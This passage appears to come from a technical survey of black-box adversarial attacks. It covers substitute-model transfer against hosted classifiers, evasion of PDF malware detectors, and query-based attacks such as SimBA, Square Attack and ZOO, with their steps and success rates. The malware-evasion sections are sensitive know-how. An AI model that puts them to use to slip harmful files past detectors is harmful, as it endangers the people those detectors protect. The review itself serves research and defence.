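Each round doubles the set, so n seeds require n·2^ρ labels after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can augment only κ randomly chosen inputs per round after the first σ rounds. The total is then n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ), a formula also given in the follow-up paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds require 3,600 queries. Another refinement reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. In one test on digits, this raised the rate at which the substitute's labels matched the target's from 78% to 89%.

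### Results on three hosted services

MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to each and attacked the resulting models. They had no access to the models' parameters. MetaMind returned only labels, and the researchers discarded the probabilities that Amazon also returned. The test therefore fairly simulated label-only access, but the targets were simple digit classifiers trained on data the researchers had supplied, not the companies' own products.

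They altered 10,000 test images using the substitute's gradient, with ε = 0.3:

| Service and its accuracy on unaltered digits | Seeds | Queries | Substitute | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, 95% | 150 test images | 9,600 | neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, 95% | 100 digits drawn by the researchers | 6,400 | neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon, 92% | 100 test images | 800 | logistic regression | 96.19% |
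| Amazon, 92% | 100 test images | 2,000 | logistic regression | 95.83% |
| Google, 92% | 100 test images | 800 | logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Google, 92% | 100 test images | 2,000 | logistic regression | 97.72% |

The 9,600 follows from doubling 150 seeds six times. The runs with 2,000 queries used both refinements.

These percentages slightly overstate the attack's success because they include the 5% to 8% of images that the models would have misclassified anyway. The changes were also large, though people can still read the digits. An ε of 0.3 lets each pixel's value change by up to 30% of its range, six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues later set for photographs.

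The attack needed few queries per image because the attacker trains the substitute once and can then use it on any number of images. In the run with hand-drawn seeds, 6,400 queries were enough to attack 10,000 images, less than one query per image. Attacks that query the target separately for each image often need thousands of queries per image.

A substitute can also get around a defence that only hides the target's gradient. In a local experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained a target partly on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15. Adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 then fooled it 10% of the time when they were computed from its own gradient, but 39% of the time when they were computed from a substitute. Training on larger changes, with ε = 0.3, cut the substitute attack's success rate to 1.3%.

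### Where transfer fails

Examples that fool the substitute may still fail against the target. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, about 99% or more of the examples fooled the substitutes, but only 64% to 69% fooled the target. They concluded that the choice of substitute has a limited effect on transfer, but it seems to have had a larger effect in their experiments with digits. With ε = 0.4, 76% of the examples made using a substitute with the same design as the target fooled the target, compared with 43% for a substitute without convolutional layers.

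Papernot and colleagues suggest that examples transfer because the gradients of the substitute and the target tend to have the same signs. The fast gradient sign method uses only these signs, so if they agreed everywhere, both models would yield the same altered image. The researchers found that the signs were strongly correlated between substitutes and target, especially for pixels near the centre of the image, where the digit is.

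Adversarial examples that fool one model are not guaranteed to fool another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a linear and a quadratic model that both classified digits with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples made for one also fooled the other more than 60% of the time. On data constructed to make the two models learn different features, small changes could still fool each model, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Fooling both required combining the two changes.

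Targeted errors are harder to transfer because both models must assign the altered input to the same wrong class. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between network architectures. Chen and colleagues compared substitutes directly with ZOO and found them much weaker, particularly for targeted errors. Other researchers, however, had already improved transfer to the image service Clarifai by crafting examples against several models at once.

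Papernot and colleagues expected more complex models and inputs with more dimensions to require more queries. For traffic signs, which have about four times as many input numbers as the digits, they started with 500 or 1,000 seeds. Doubling 1,000 seeds six times leads to 64,000 queries. Ten seeds for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make 10,000 seeds, and six doublings would lead to 640,000 queries, with no assurance that the substitute would be good enough.

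Much of the later research was on making examples transfer better. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides the methods into those that optimize each change directly against one or more substitutes and those that train a generative model to produce the altered inputs.

### Malware that must still work

An attacker who alters malware has to preserve what it does. Unlike a small change to a photograph's pixels, a small change to a malware file can stop it from opening or disable its malicious code. A large change may also leave its behaviour intact. In one example from *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), a PDF file grew to fourteen times its original size and still did the same harm. The number of bytes or features changed is therefore a poor measure of whether an attack has succeeded, so researchers have to run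 the altered file in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can observe its behaviour.

Translating a change in features back into a file is also difficult. An attacker who adds content to alter one feature may also change the file's size and the positions of other elements, and thus many other features. Biggio and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only additions and by altering lists of feature values. Xu and colleagues point out that Biggio's group never produced working files.

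Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, a live research service that scores how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. They altered 100 malicious files offline, submitted only the finished versions, and used a separate analysis service to check that these were still malicious. The median score fell from almost 100% to between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knew only some of the features could lower it to about a third, and one who also knew the training data and the type of classifier could lower it no further than 28%.

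One of their methods used a support vector machine as a substitute for PDFrate, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The altered files ended up far on the legitimate side of the substitute's boundary, but PDFrate still gave them a median score of around 30%, another sign of imperfect transfer. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack also exploited a flaw in how PDFrate extracted features, so its success may not carry over to other detectors.

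Šrndić and Laskov also tested a defence on a local copy of the classifier. Adding examples of an expected attack to the training data worked against that exact attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary search without a substitute model. The search makes random changes to a malicious file, discards versions that no longer work in a sandbox, and continues from those the detector scores as least malicious. They tested it on local copies of PDFrate and of Hidost, a detector meant to resist evasion. Hidost's designers had reported that the strongest attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. The search found working, undetected versions of all 500 test files for both detectors. It could remove and replace content as well as add it, while *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers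 against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) notes that most other attacks on real files only added content.

Attacks transferred almost entirely in one direction, from Hidost to PDFrate. For 388 of the 500 files, versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' features, since evading Hidost requires changes to a file's structure that also affect PDFrate's features, whereas the changes that fool PDFrate have little effect on Hidost's.

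The search depended heavily on scores, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make the search infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that an attack can succeed without them. Its attacker learns only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file and whether the file still works. The attack measures its progress by counting how many random changes it takes to flip each of these answers. It also succeeded on all 500 files against both detectors.

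Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. Their attack evaded Hidost with 62% of the files, compared with 50% for Xu and colleagues' score-based search and 8% for a simpler random search. Against the strictest version of PDFrate, the figures were 35%, 26% and 5%. The score-based search was at a disadvantage because Dang and colleagues had switched off its ability to reuse changes that had worked on earlier files. They suspect that their method did better because it measures progress by how close a file is to breaking as well as how close it is to being accepted.

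Most of Dang and colleagues' successful attacks still took hundreds of queries per file, and the versions submitted in those queries resembled one another. They suggest that a detector could record past queries and look for clusters of similar files, but they did not test this defence.

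## Image experiments that search pixels using the model's scores, 2016 to 2020

From December 2016, researchers attacked image classifiers with searches guided by the model's scores, much as Xu and colleagues had attacked malware detectors. These searches change some of the pixels, check the new score and keep the change if it helps. They don't use a substitute model or a gradient estimate. The first of these attacks could take tens of thousands of queries per image. By the end of 2019, the best one averaged fewer than 200 queries against standard ImageNet classifiers.

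### Changing one random pixel

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan first asked whether changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify an image. Networks usually receive images rescaled to have values on both sides of zero. Their test picks a random pixel, replaces each of its colour values with a number of magnitude p and the same sign as the original, and checks whether the predicted label is now wrong. If the label is wrong, they call the pixel critical. The test needs only the predicted label.

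They ran it on 1,000 images from each of several collections, making half as many tries per image as the image has pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical when p was 100, but a value that large can lie far outside the range of a real image, so many of these inputs were not valid pictures. Smaller changes sometimes worked too. With p = 1, changing one pixel made the classifier label an automobile as a truck. Critical pixels were rarer in handwritten digits, where most of the image is background, and in 96×96 photographs, where each pixel matters less. For ImageNet, the researchers changed 50 random pixels at a time, about 0.1% of the image.

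### Greedy local search

Their second attack chooses pixels more carefully and always produces a valid image. It uses the true class's probability as a guide:

1. Pick a random 10% of the pixels as candidates.
2. For each candidate, change only that pixel in the current image and query the model for the true class's probability.
3. Select the five candidates whose changes lowered the probability most.
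4. Change all five in the image and check the label. If it is wrong, stop.
5. Otherwise, take the pixels in a small square around each of the five as the new candidates and return to step 2.

In step 3, the published pseudocode sorts the candidates in the opposite order, which would select the least useful pixels, but the accompanying text says that larger decreases are more useful.

Step 2 uses the same replacement as the random test, with no fixed limit on p, so some of the queries may not be valid images either, and an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files could not send those. Step 4 instead multiplies each colour value by 1.5 and wraps the result around if it leaves the valid range. If the range is −1 to 1, 0.4 becomes 0.6, but 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8, so a bright pixel turns dark. After changing a pixel, the attack leaves it alone for 30 rounds.

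Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the results with those of the fast gradient sign method, which sees the model's gradient and changes every pixel:

| Images and network | Error on original images | Error after local search | Pixels changed by local search | Error after gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 70.69% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 85.51% |
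| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 85.05% |

The error rates include images that the networks already got wrong, which matters most for ImageNet. If those images stayed wrong, local search fooled VGG CNN-S on about 85% of the images that network had classified correctly. For VGG-19, the figure was only 48%, compared with 72% for the gradient sign method. This white-box method also did better than local search on the 96×96 photographs when the networks lacked batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network. With batch normalization, the gradient sign method produced no adversarial examples in several tests. Local search beat this fast one-step attack on many networks, but the comparison did not include a slower white-box attack such as Carlini and Wagner's.

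The paper reports seconds per image instead of queries, but its settings are enough to estimate the maximum number of queries. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the first round tests about 5,000 of them. Each later round tests at most 500, in five squares of 100 pixels. With a limit of 150 rounds, the attack can make about 80,000 queries. Most successful attacks probably needed far fewer. On VGG CNN-S, successful attacks changed about 216 pixels on average, which takes 43 rounds and at most 26,000 queries if the search rarely returns to the same pixel.

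Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan argue that the search approximates the gradient without computing it. As evidence, they ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs by the size of the true gradient. The top 10% of pixels contained more than 23% of those the attack had chosen, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Training a network on examples from the attack improved its resistance to new examples by only 1 to 2%. Li and colleagues later adapted the search to commercial image detectors.

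The same paper defined a harder goal, k-misclassification, in which the true label must not appear among the model's k highest-ranked labels. With k = 1, this is ordinary misclassification. The goal matters for systems that return several labels, because a user may still find the right one in second or third place. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack raised the misclassification rate from 16.54% to 97.89% for k = 1 and from 1.84% to 60% for k = 4. Successful attacks changed 3.2% of the pixels for k = 1 and 7.3% for k = 4.

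### One pixel, and whole populations of images

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, again changed a single pixel, but searched for its best position and colour. They used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. Each of their 400 candidates consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The usual formula creates a new candidate by taking an existing one and adding a multiple, here half, of the difference between two others. The new candidate replaced its parent only if it scored better, which meant a higher probability for the target class in a targeted attack and a lower probability for the true class in the untargeted attack on ImageNet.

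Su and colleagues' best-known results are success rates of 64% to 73% against three networks. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which Kaggle, a data-science platform, had rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded some of the images, and they included images that the networks already misclassified. On the original CIFAR-10, using only correctly classified images and a somewhat smaller search, the attack fooled the networks on 23% to 35% of images. On ImageNet, it fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16% of 150 images. The average search took between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues counted an untargeted success if any of nine targeted attacks worked, so fully testing one image could take nine searches.

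Random changes to random pixels fooled two of the networks on 42% and 50% of the Kaggle images. They fooled the third on only 16%, while differential evolution fooled it on 64%. The size of differential evolution's advantage is uncertain because the paper gives the random attack's budget both as 100 tries and as 80,000 evaluations.

Allowing more pixels makes an attack much more effective. Su and colleagues list a success rate of about 98% on CIFAR-10 for local search, which changed 30 to 33 pixels, and 31% to 35% for their own attack, which changed one. The 98% is Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's error rate, which includes images the networks had already misclassified, but the gap remains large when those images are excluded.

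*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) evolves whole images instead of single pixels. It adds random noise to the original to create a population, combines the images that come closest to the attacker's goal, and makes further random changes to their offspring. It keeps the best images for the next generation. Alzantot and colleagues report that its targeted attacks need significantly fewer queries than earlier black-box methods. *BreakingBED* (2021), a study of attacks on compressed networks, describes GenAttack as faster than local search, which it calls simple but computationally intensive.

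GenAttack does not use gradients, so it can also get past defences that rely on gradient masking. These defences make the gradient uninformative, for instance by making the scores almost flat around each input, but adversarial examples still exist nearby.

### SimBA: add a direction or subtract it

An attacker can also search without a population. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker need not be careful about the direction in which to approach it. Their attack, SimBA, has a fixed set of directions that are at right angles to one another and have length 1. At each step it picks an unused direction q at random and queries x + δ + εq, where δ is the change so far. If the true class's probability falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries x + δ − εq, and if that does not help either, it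 discards the direction. The update is therefore

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + α_t·q_t, where α_t is ε, −ε or 0.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.67. If adding εq raises it to 0.68 and subtracting εq lowers it to 0.65, SimBA subtracts.

Since the directions are at right angles, steps cannot cancel out, and the ℓ2 length of the change after T steps is at most ε√T. Guo and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and allowed 10,000 steps in an untargeted attack, so the length could have reached 20. The average was about 4, which corresponds to about 400 accepted steps.

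In the simplest version, each direction is one colour channel of one pixel. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth waves that spread across the image, taken from the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform. For 98% of randomly chosen waves, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the true class's probability, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions. The waves also lowered that probability by more on average.

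Guo and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. They compared SimBA with Ilyas and colleagues' gradient estimation and with Bandits, a later gradient-estimation method that reuses information from earlier steps:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, Ilyas and colleagues | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
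| Bandits | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA, single pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT, waves | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

A few difficult images raised SimBA's average query counts above its medians, which were 944 with pixels and 582 with waves. In targeted attacks, the pixel version succeeded on every image, using 7,899 queries on average. The wave version had a lower median but failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, because low frequencies alone could not produce the necessary change.

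SimBA's success rates are lower under a fixed limit on the change to the image. In later tests with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception v3.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried SimBA with directions derived from adversarial gradients. They worked much better than single pixels but generally no better than the waves, so well-tuned waves appear to be about the best directions SimBA can use if it uses the same set for every image.

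### The parsimonious attack

In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) made the search space for attacks under an ℓ∞ limit much smaller by searching only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every number has changed by either +ε or −ε. If the model were linear, the best change would move every number by the full ε, as the fast gradient sign method does. They found that this is also mostly true of changes found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps within the limit.

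For an image with n numbers, there are still 2ⁿ corners to search, so Moon and colleagues began with large square blocks. For ImageNet, they divided a 256×256 grid into blocks of 32×32, which gives 64 blocks for each colour and 192 in total. The attack starts with −ε everywhere and measures how much switching each block to +ε would increase the classifier's error. It ranks the blocks by this gain, then measures the first block's gain again, because earlier switches may have changed it. If the new gain is positive and at least as high as the next block's old gain, the attack switches the block without measuring the others again. A second pass switches blocks back where that increases the error. The attack then divides each block into four and continues, although most attacks succeed before the blocks become very small.

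This shortcut saves many queries, but it is guaranteed to find the best block only if the gain from switching a block never grows as the attack switches others. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample in which switching the first pixel raises the gain from switching the second from 0.57 to 1.43. But on real images, a greedy search of this kind found changes about as damaging as PGD's.

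The attack needs only the score of the true class, or of the target class in a targeted attack. Moon and colleagues tested it against Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 98.5% of the images, with an average of 722 queries. Bandits succeeded on 94.9% with an average of 1,030, and Ilyas and colleagues' method on 80.3% with an average of 1,660. Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so these figures understate the difference. On the images where Ilyas and colleagues' method succeeded, Moon and colleagues' attack averaged 376 queries and Bandits 603, compared with 1,660 for Ilyas and colleagues' method.

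### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also used blocks of +ε and −ε but let their position vary freely. Their ℓ∞ attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour in each stripe.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε at random.
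3. Query the new image. Keep it if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The loss is L = f_y − max_{k≠y} f_k, the true class's score minus the highest other score. For the dog photograph in the earlier example, it falls from 0.43 to 0.18 to −0.08, at which point the label is "fox". The attack uses more information than SimBA or the parsimonious attack because it needs the highest other score as well as the true class's. On a 224×224 image, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels wide at the start to 3 pixels near the end of a 10,000-query search.

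Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack cannot change each pixel independently because a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. The ℓ2 version therefore removes the change from one window and uses the freed amount in another.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. SignHunter, one of the other attacks, estimates only the signs of the gradient. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks:

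| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.5%, 722 | not reported | not reported |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 471 | 99.9%, 129 | 99.7%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 31 |

The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the successful images.

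With an ℓ2 limit of 5, the Square Attack failed on fewer than 1% of images for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and on 7.1% for Inception v3. Against Inception v3, SimBA-DCT succeeded on far fewer images than the Square Attack. It used fewer queries on average, 651 compared with 1,100, but on the images where SimBA-DCT, Bandits and the Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA-DCT needed 647 queries and the Square Attack 352.

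### Why random search can beat gradient estimation

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, still divides score-based attacks into those that estimate gradients and those that search at random. To estimate a gradient, an attacker queries the model with slightly altered copies of the image just to choose a direction. In a random search, every query tests a possible next image. The attacker keeps it if the loss falls, and doesn't need to know how steeply the score changes. Gradient estimation also requires choices such as the size of the test changes and of the steps. Moon and colleagues found that Bandits' results varied considerably with such settings, while their own attack has only one, the initial block size.

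Random search can also make large changes from the start. The Square Attack can switch the change to a pixel value from −ε to +ε, crossing the whole permitted range in one step, so it can cross regions where the scores are almost flat and gradients are useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit classifier whose gradients were known to mislead ℓ2 attacks. With an ℓ2 limit of 2, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8% after PGD with 100 restarts, 80.1% after Bandits, and 16.7% after one run of the Square Attack.

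Random search is not especially efficient on its own, and the choice of changes to try makes a large difference. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels but scattered them at random, each with its own random signs, the average against ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. That was better than Bandits but much worse than SignHunter's 129. Squares in which every pixel had its own signs needed 153 queries, and rectangles with the same sign throughout each colour needed 93. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

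Squares suit these networks because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters, such as 3×3 windows, at every position in the image. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole window. If an attacker can change 36 pixels, a 6×6 square covers 16 complete 3×3 windows, a 4×9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3×12 rectangle covers 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that shapes as close as possible to a square cover the most windows. They also proved that a random search converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but this proof does not cover the final attack because it assumes a smooth function, no limit on the change and independent signs for each pixel.

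A white-box attack can still take less computation when the gradient is informative. On another test with handwritten digits, against a network trained on adversarial examples, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, but it used up to a million queries per image (50 runs of 20,000).

### GreedyPixel and searches guided by a substitute

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returned to changing one pixel at a time, in an order set by the size of a substitute model's gradient at each pixel. For each pixel in turn, the attack queries the target with all eight combinations of +ε and −ε across the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. A poor substitute can therefore waste queries but cannot make the attack accept a change that raises the loss.

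With ε = 4/255, about a third of the limit in the Square Attack's tests, GreedyPixel fooled a CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 images with an average of 1,997 queries. One pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image but about 400,000 for a 224×224 image. With 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel can reach only 2,500 of the larger image's 50,176 pixels. At that limit, it fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of ImageNet images and a vision transformer, a network not built mainly from convolutions, on 37.8%. With 400,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9%.

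The substitute helped less than one might expect, since the attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded on 54.9% of images when Wang and colleagues visited the pixels in random order. Ranking the pixels by the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker cannot see, raised the success rate to 86.1%.

GreedyPixel's main advantage over earlier searches is that its changes are harder to see. Thirty people compared altered images with the originals and judged 49 of its 50 ImageNet examples indistinguishable under the ε limit. Wang and colleagues call it the strongest black-box attack to date but did not compare it experimentally with the Square Attack or the parsimonious attack. Moon and colleagues had reported 81.3% success on ImageNet with a smaller ε of 0.01 and only 10,000 queries, although against a different network.

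*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every attack that limits the number of changed pixels as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. Sparse-RS, a random search for this setting, picks both at random, which makes it slow when a gradient could have guided the choice. The paper's own attack still accepts changes according to the loss, but it chooses which ones to try using the gradient, which requires white-box access.

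## Image experiments that estimate gradients from scores, 2017 to 2019

An attacker can also use scores to estimate how steeply the classifier's loss rises or falls around an image, then use this estimate in place of the gradient in a white-box attack. The general technique is zeroth-order optimization, which minimizes a function using only its values. In 2017, such an attack on a single ImageNet photograph could take millions of queries. By 2019, the best untargeted attacks of this kind averaged a few hundred.

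### ZOO measures one number at a time

Chen and colleagues based ZOO on Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. ZOO minimizes the same sum, ‖x − x₀‖₂² + c·f(x), where x₀ is the original image, but calculates the loss f from log scores instead of logits. They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which would otherwise obscure changes in the other scores. They set the required margin κ to 0, so in a targeted attack f reaches zero once the target class has the highest score, leaving only the distance to reduce. In an untargeted attack, f is the log score of the true class minus the highest other log score.

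ZOO estimates the slope of f for each number in the image with a symmetric difference quotient:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

The vector eᵢ changes only the i-th number, and h is 0.0001. Measuring on both sides of x cancels the main effect of curvature, so the error shrinks with h². Each round of the attack works as follows:

1. Choose 128 numbers at random.
2. For each one, query the image with that number raised by h, and again with it lowered by h.
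3. Convert the scores into values of f and calculate ĝᵢ.
4. Adjust all 128 numbers using Adam, a standard method for training neural networks.

A round therefore takes 256 queries. Adam keeps a running average of each number's slope, divides it by a running measure of the slope's size and multiplies the result by a fixed step size, so a number with a small but steady slope moves about as far as one with a large slope. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which accounts for curvature and needs only one extra query per round, but it was usually slower and changed the image more.

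### Why ZOO needs a smaller search space

Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes images of 299×299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. At two queries per number, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. Adjusting 128 numbers at a time lets the attack make progress before it has measured every slope, but there are still 268,203 numbers to adjust. They also reduced the work in three other ways.

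The attack can search for a low-resolution perturbation, such as 32×32 pixels, and enlarge it to match the full-resolution photograph before adding it. With three color channels, a perturbation of that size has 3,072 values, so estimating the slope for each value once takes 6,144 queries, at two per value.

Such a coarse perturbation may be unable to fool the classifier. For difficult images, the attack therefore starts at 32×32 pixels and moves to 64×64 and then 128×128, keeping the changes it has already found. Chen and colleagues call this a hierarchical attack.

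In these larger spaces, the attack also uses importance sampling, choosing numbers more often from regions where the perturbation has already grown large. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners.

### ZOO against white-box and substitute attacks

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with two attacks through a substitute model, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. They used 200 images for untargeted attacks and 100 for targeted ones, with every wrong class as a target. These images were small enough that ZOO did not need the three economies. Each cell gives the success rate and, where reported, the average ℓ2 change:

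| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.38 |
| ZOO | 100%, 1.50 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 100%, 0.20 | 96.8%, 0.40 |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3%, 3.61 | 26.7%, 5.27 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 |

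ZOO almost matched the white-box attack, which suggests that its gradient estimates were accurate enough to replace the true gradient. The comparison with the substitute attack is less fair. The substitute had the same design as the target, which helped it, but it was trained on only 150 images expanded by five rounds of augmentation, which used at most 4,800 labels for the whole experiment. ZOO could use 256,000 queries in one run on a single CIFAR-10 image, and it repeated the run with up to nine values of c.

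Substitutes trained on more data do much better. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) proposed another gradient-estimation attack in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, and the supplement to the later version of their paper also measures transfer attacks in which the attacker had a representative set of training data. Examples made with many small gradient steps on one CIFAR-10 network fooled another in 99% of untargeted attacks and 72% to 80% of targeted ones. Chen and colleagues' low figures therefore show the weakness of a substitute built from few images, not of transfer in general.

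On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 150 images that Inception v3 classified correctly, using a 32×32 perturbation. They limited each attack to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient at the original resolution would take. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images with an average ℓ2 change of 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. They did not test an attack using a substitute model because they considered it impractical to train one for a network this large.

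Their only targeted ImageNet attack used a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The network gave "bagel" a score of 97% and the chosen target, "grand piano", 0.0006%. With all three efficiency techniques, the attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. It continued to 20,000 rounds, about 5.1 million queries, to make the change smaller. Without importance sampling, the first success came 2,176 rounds later, and without the hierarchical enlargement the attack failed. The techniques helped with this hard image, but one picture is not enough to estimate how much they help on average.

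### Coordinates and random directions

Most later attacks in this line change many numbers at once. Suppose the dog photograph from the earlier example had only two numbers. With "fox" as the target, its loss is 1.00, and suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first number and by 1 per unit of the second. The true gradient is therefore (3, 1). An attacker who doesn't know this moves the image by 0.01 in each direction shown below and then by the same amount in the opposite direction:

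| Direction | Loss at the two points | Slope | Slope times direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.03 and 0.97 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1.04 and 0.96 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | 1.02 and 0.98 | 2 | (2, −2) |

Measuring each number separately takes four queries, and adding the two results gives the exact gradient, (3, 1). Measuring along a direction such as (1, 1) takes only two queries but gives the inaccurate estimate (4, 4), because each number's estimate also includes the effect of the other. The direction (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second number. Stepping against either estimate still lowers the loss. The two estimates average to (3, 1), so the errors cancel if the attacker averages the estimates from enough random directions.

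The random method saves only two queries when the input has two numbers, but when it has 268,203, the attacker can take a rough step after two queries instead of using more than half a million to estimate the full gradient.

### Measuring groups of numbers

Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the true gradient in the fast gradient sign method with difference quotients. To save queries, they divided the image's numbers into random groups and moved all k numbers in a group together. They used the group's average slope for every member:

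(g(x + δv) − g(x − δv)) / 2δk,

where g is the function whose slope the attacker wants, δ is the size of the test change, and v is 1 for numbers in the group and 0 elsewhere. In the two-number example, putting both numbers in one group gives the estimate (2, 2). On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, groups of eight would reduce the cost of a gradient from 6,144 queries to 768. An alternative is to measure slopes along the directions in which natural images vary most, but the attacker then needs a representative set of images to find these directions.

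In the later version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji and colleagues report that untargeted attacks with a single gradient step succeeded close to 90% of the time on digits and CIFAR-10, using 200 to 800 queries. Attacks with many steps, targeted and untargeted, reached about 100% with around 8,000 queries. By their count, ZOO used about 1.5 million queries per digit and 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image, or 192 and 67 times as many as the multi-step attacks. Part of the difference arises because ZOO keeps making queries to find a small ℓ2 change, whereas the attacks by Bhagoji and colleagues only had to stay within an ℓ∞ limit.

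The choice of loss also strongly affected the success rate. Bhagoji and colleagues measured every slope and took one step. With a loss based on the gap between two log scores, this attack fooled the classifier on 86% to 99% of images, depending on the network, compared with 49% to 69% for a loss based on the true class's score alone.

### NES and SPSA: averages over random directions

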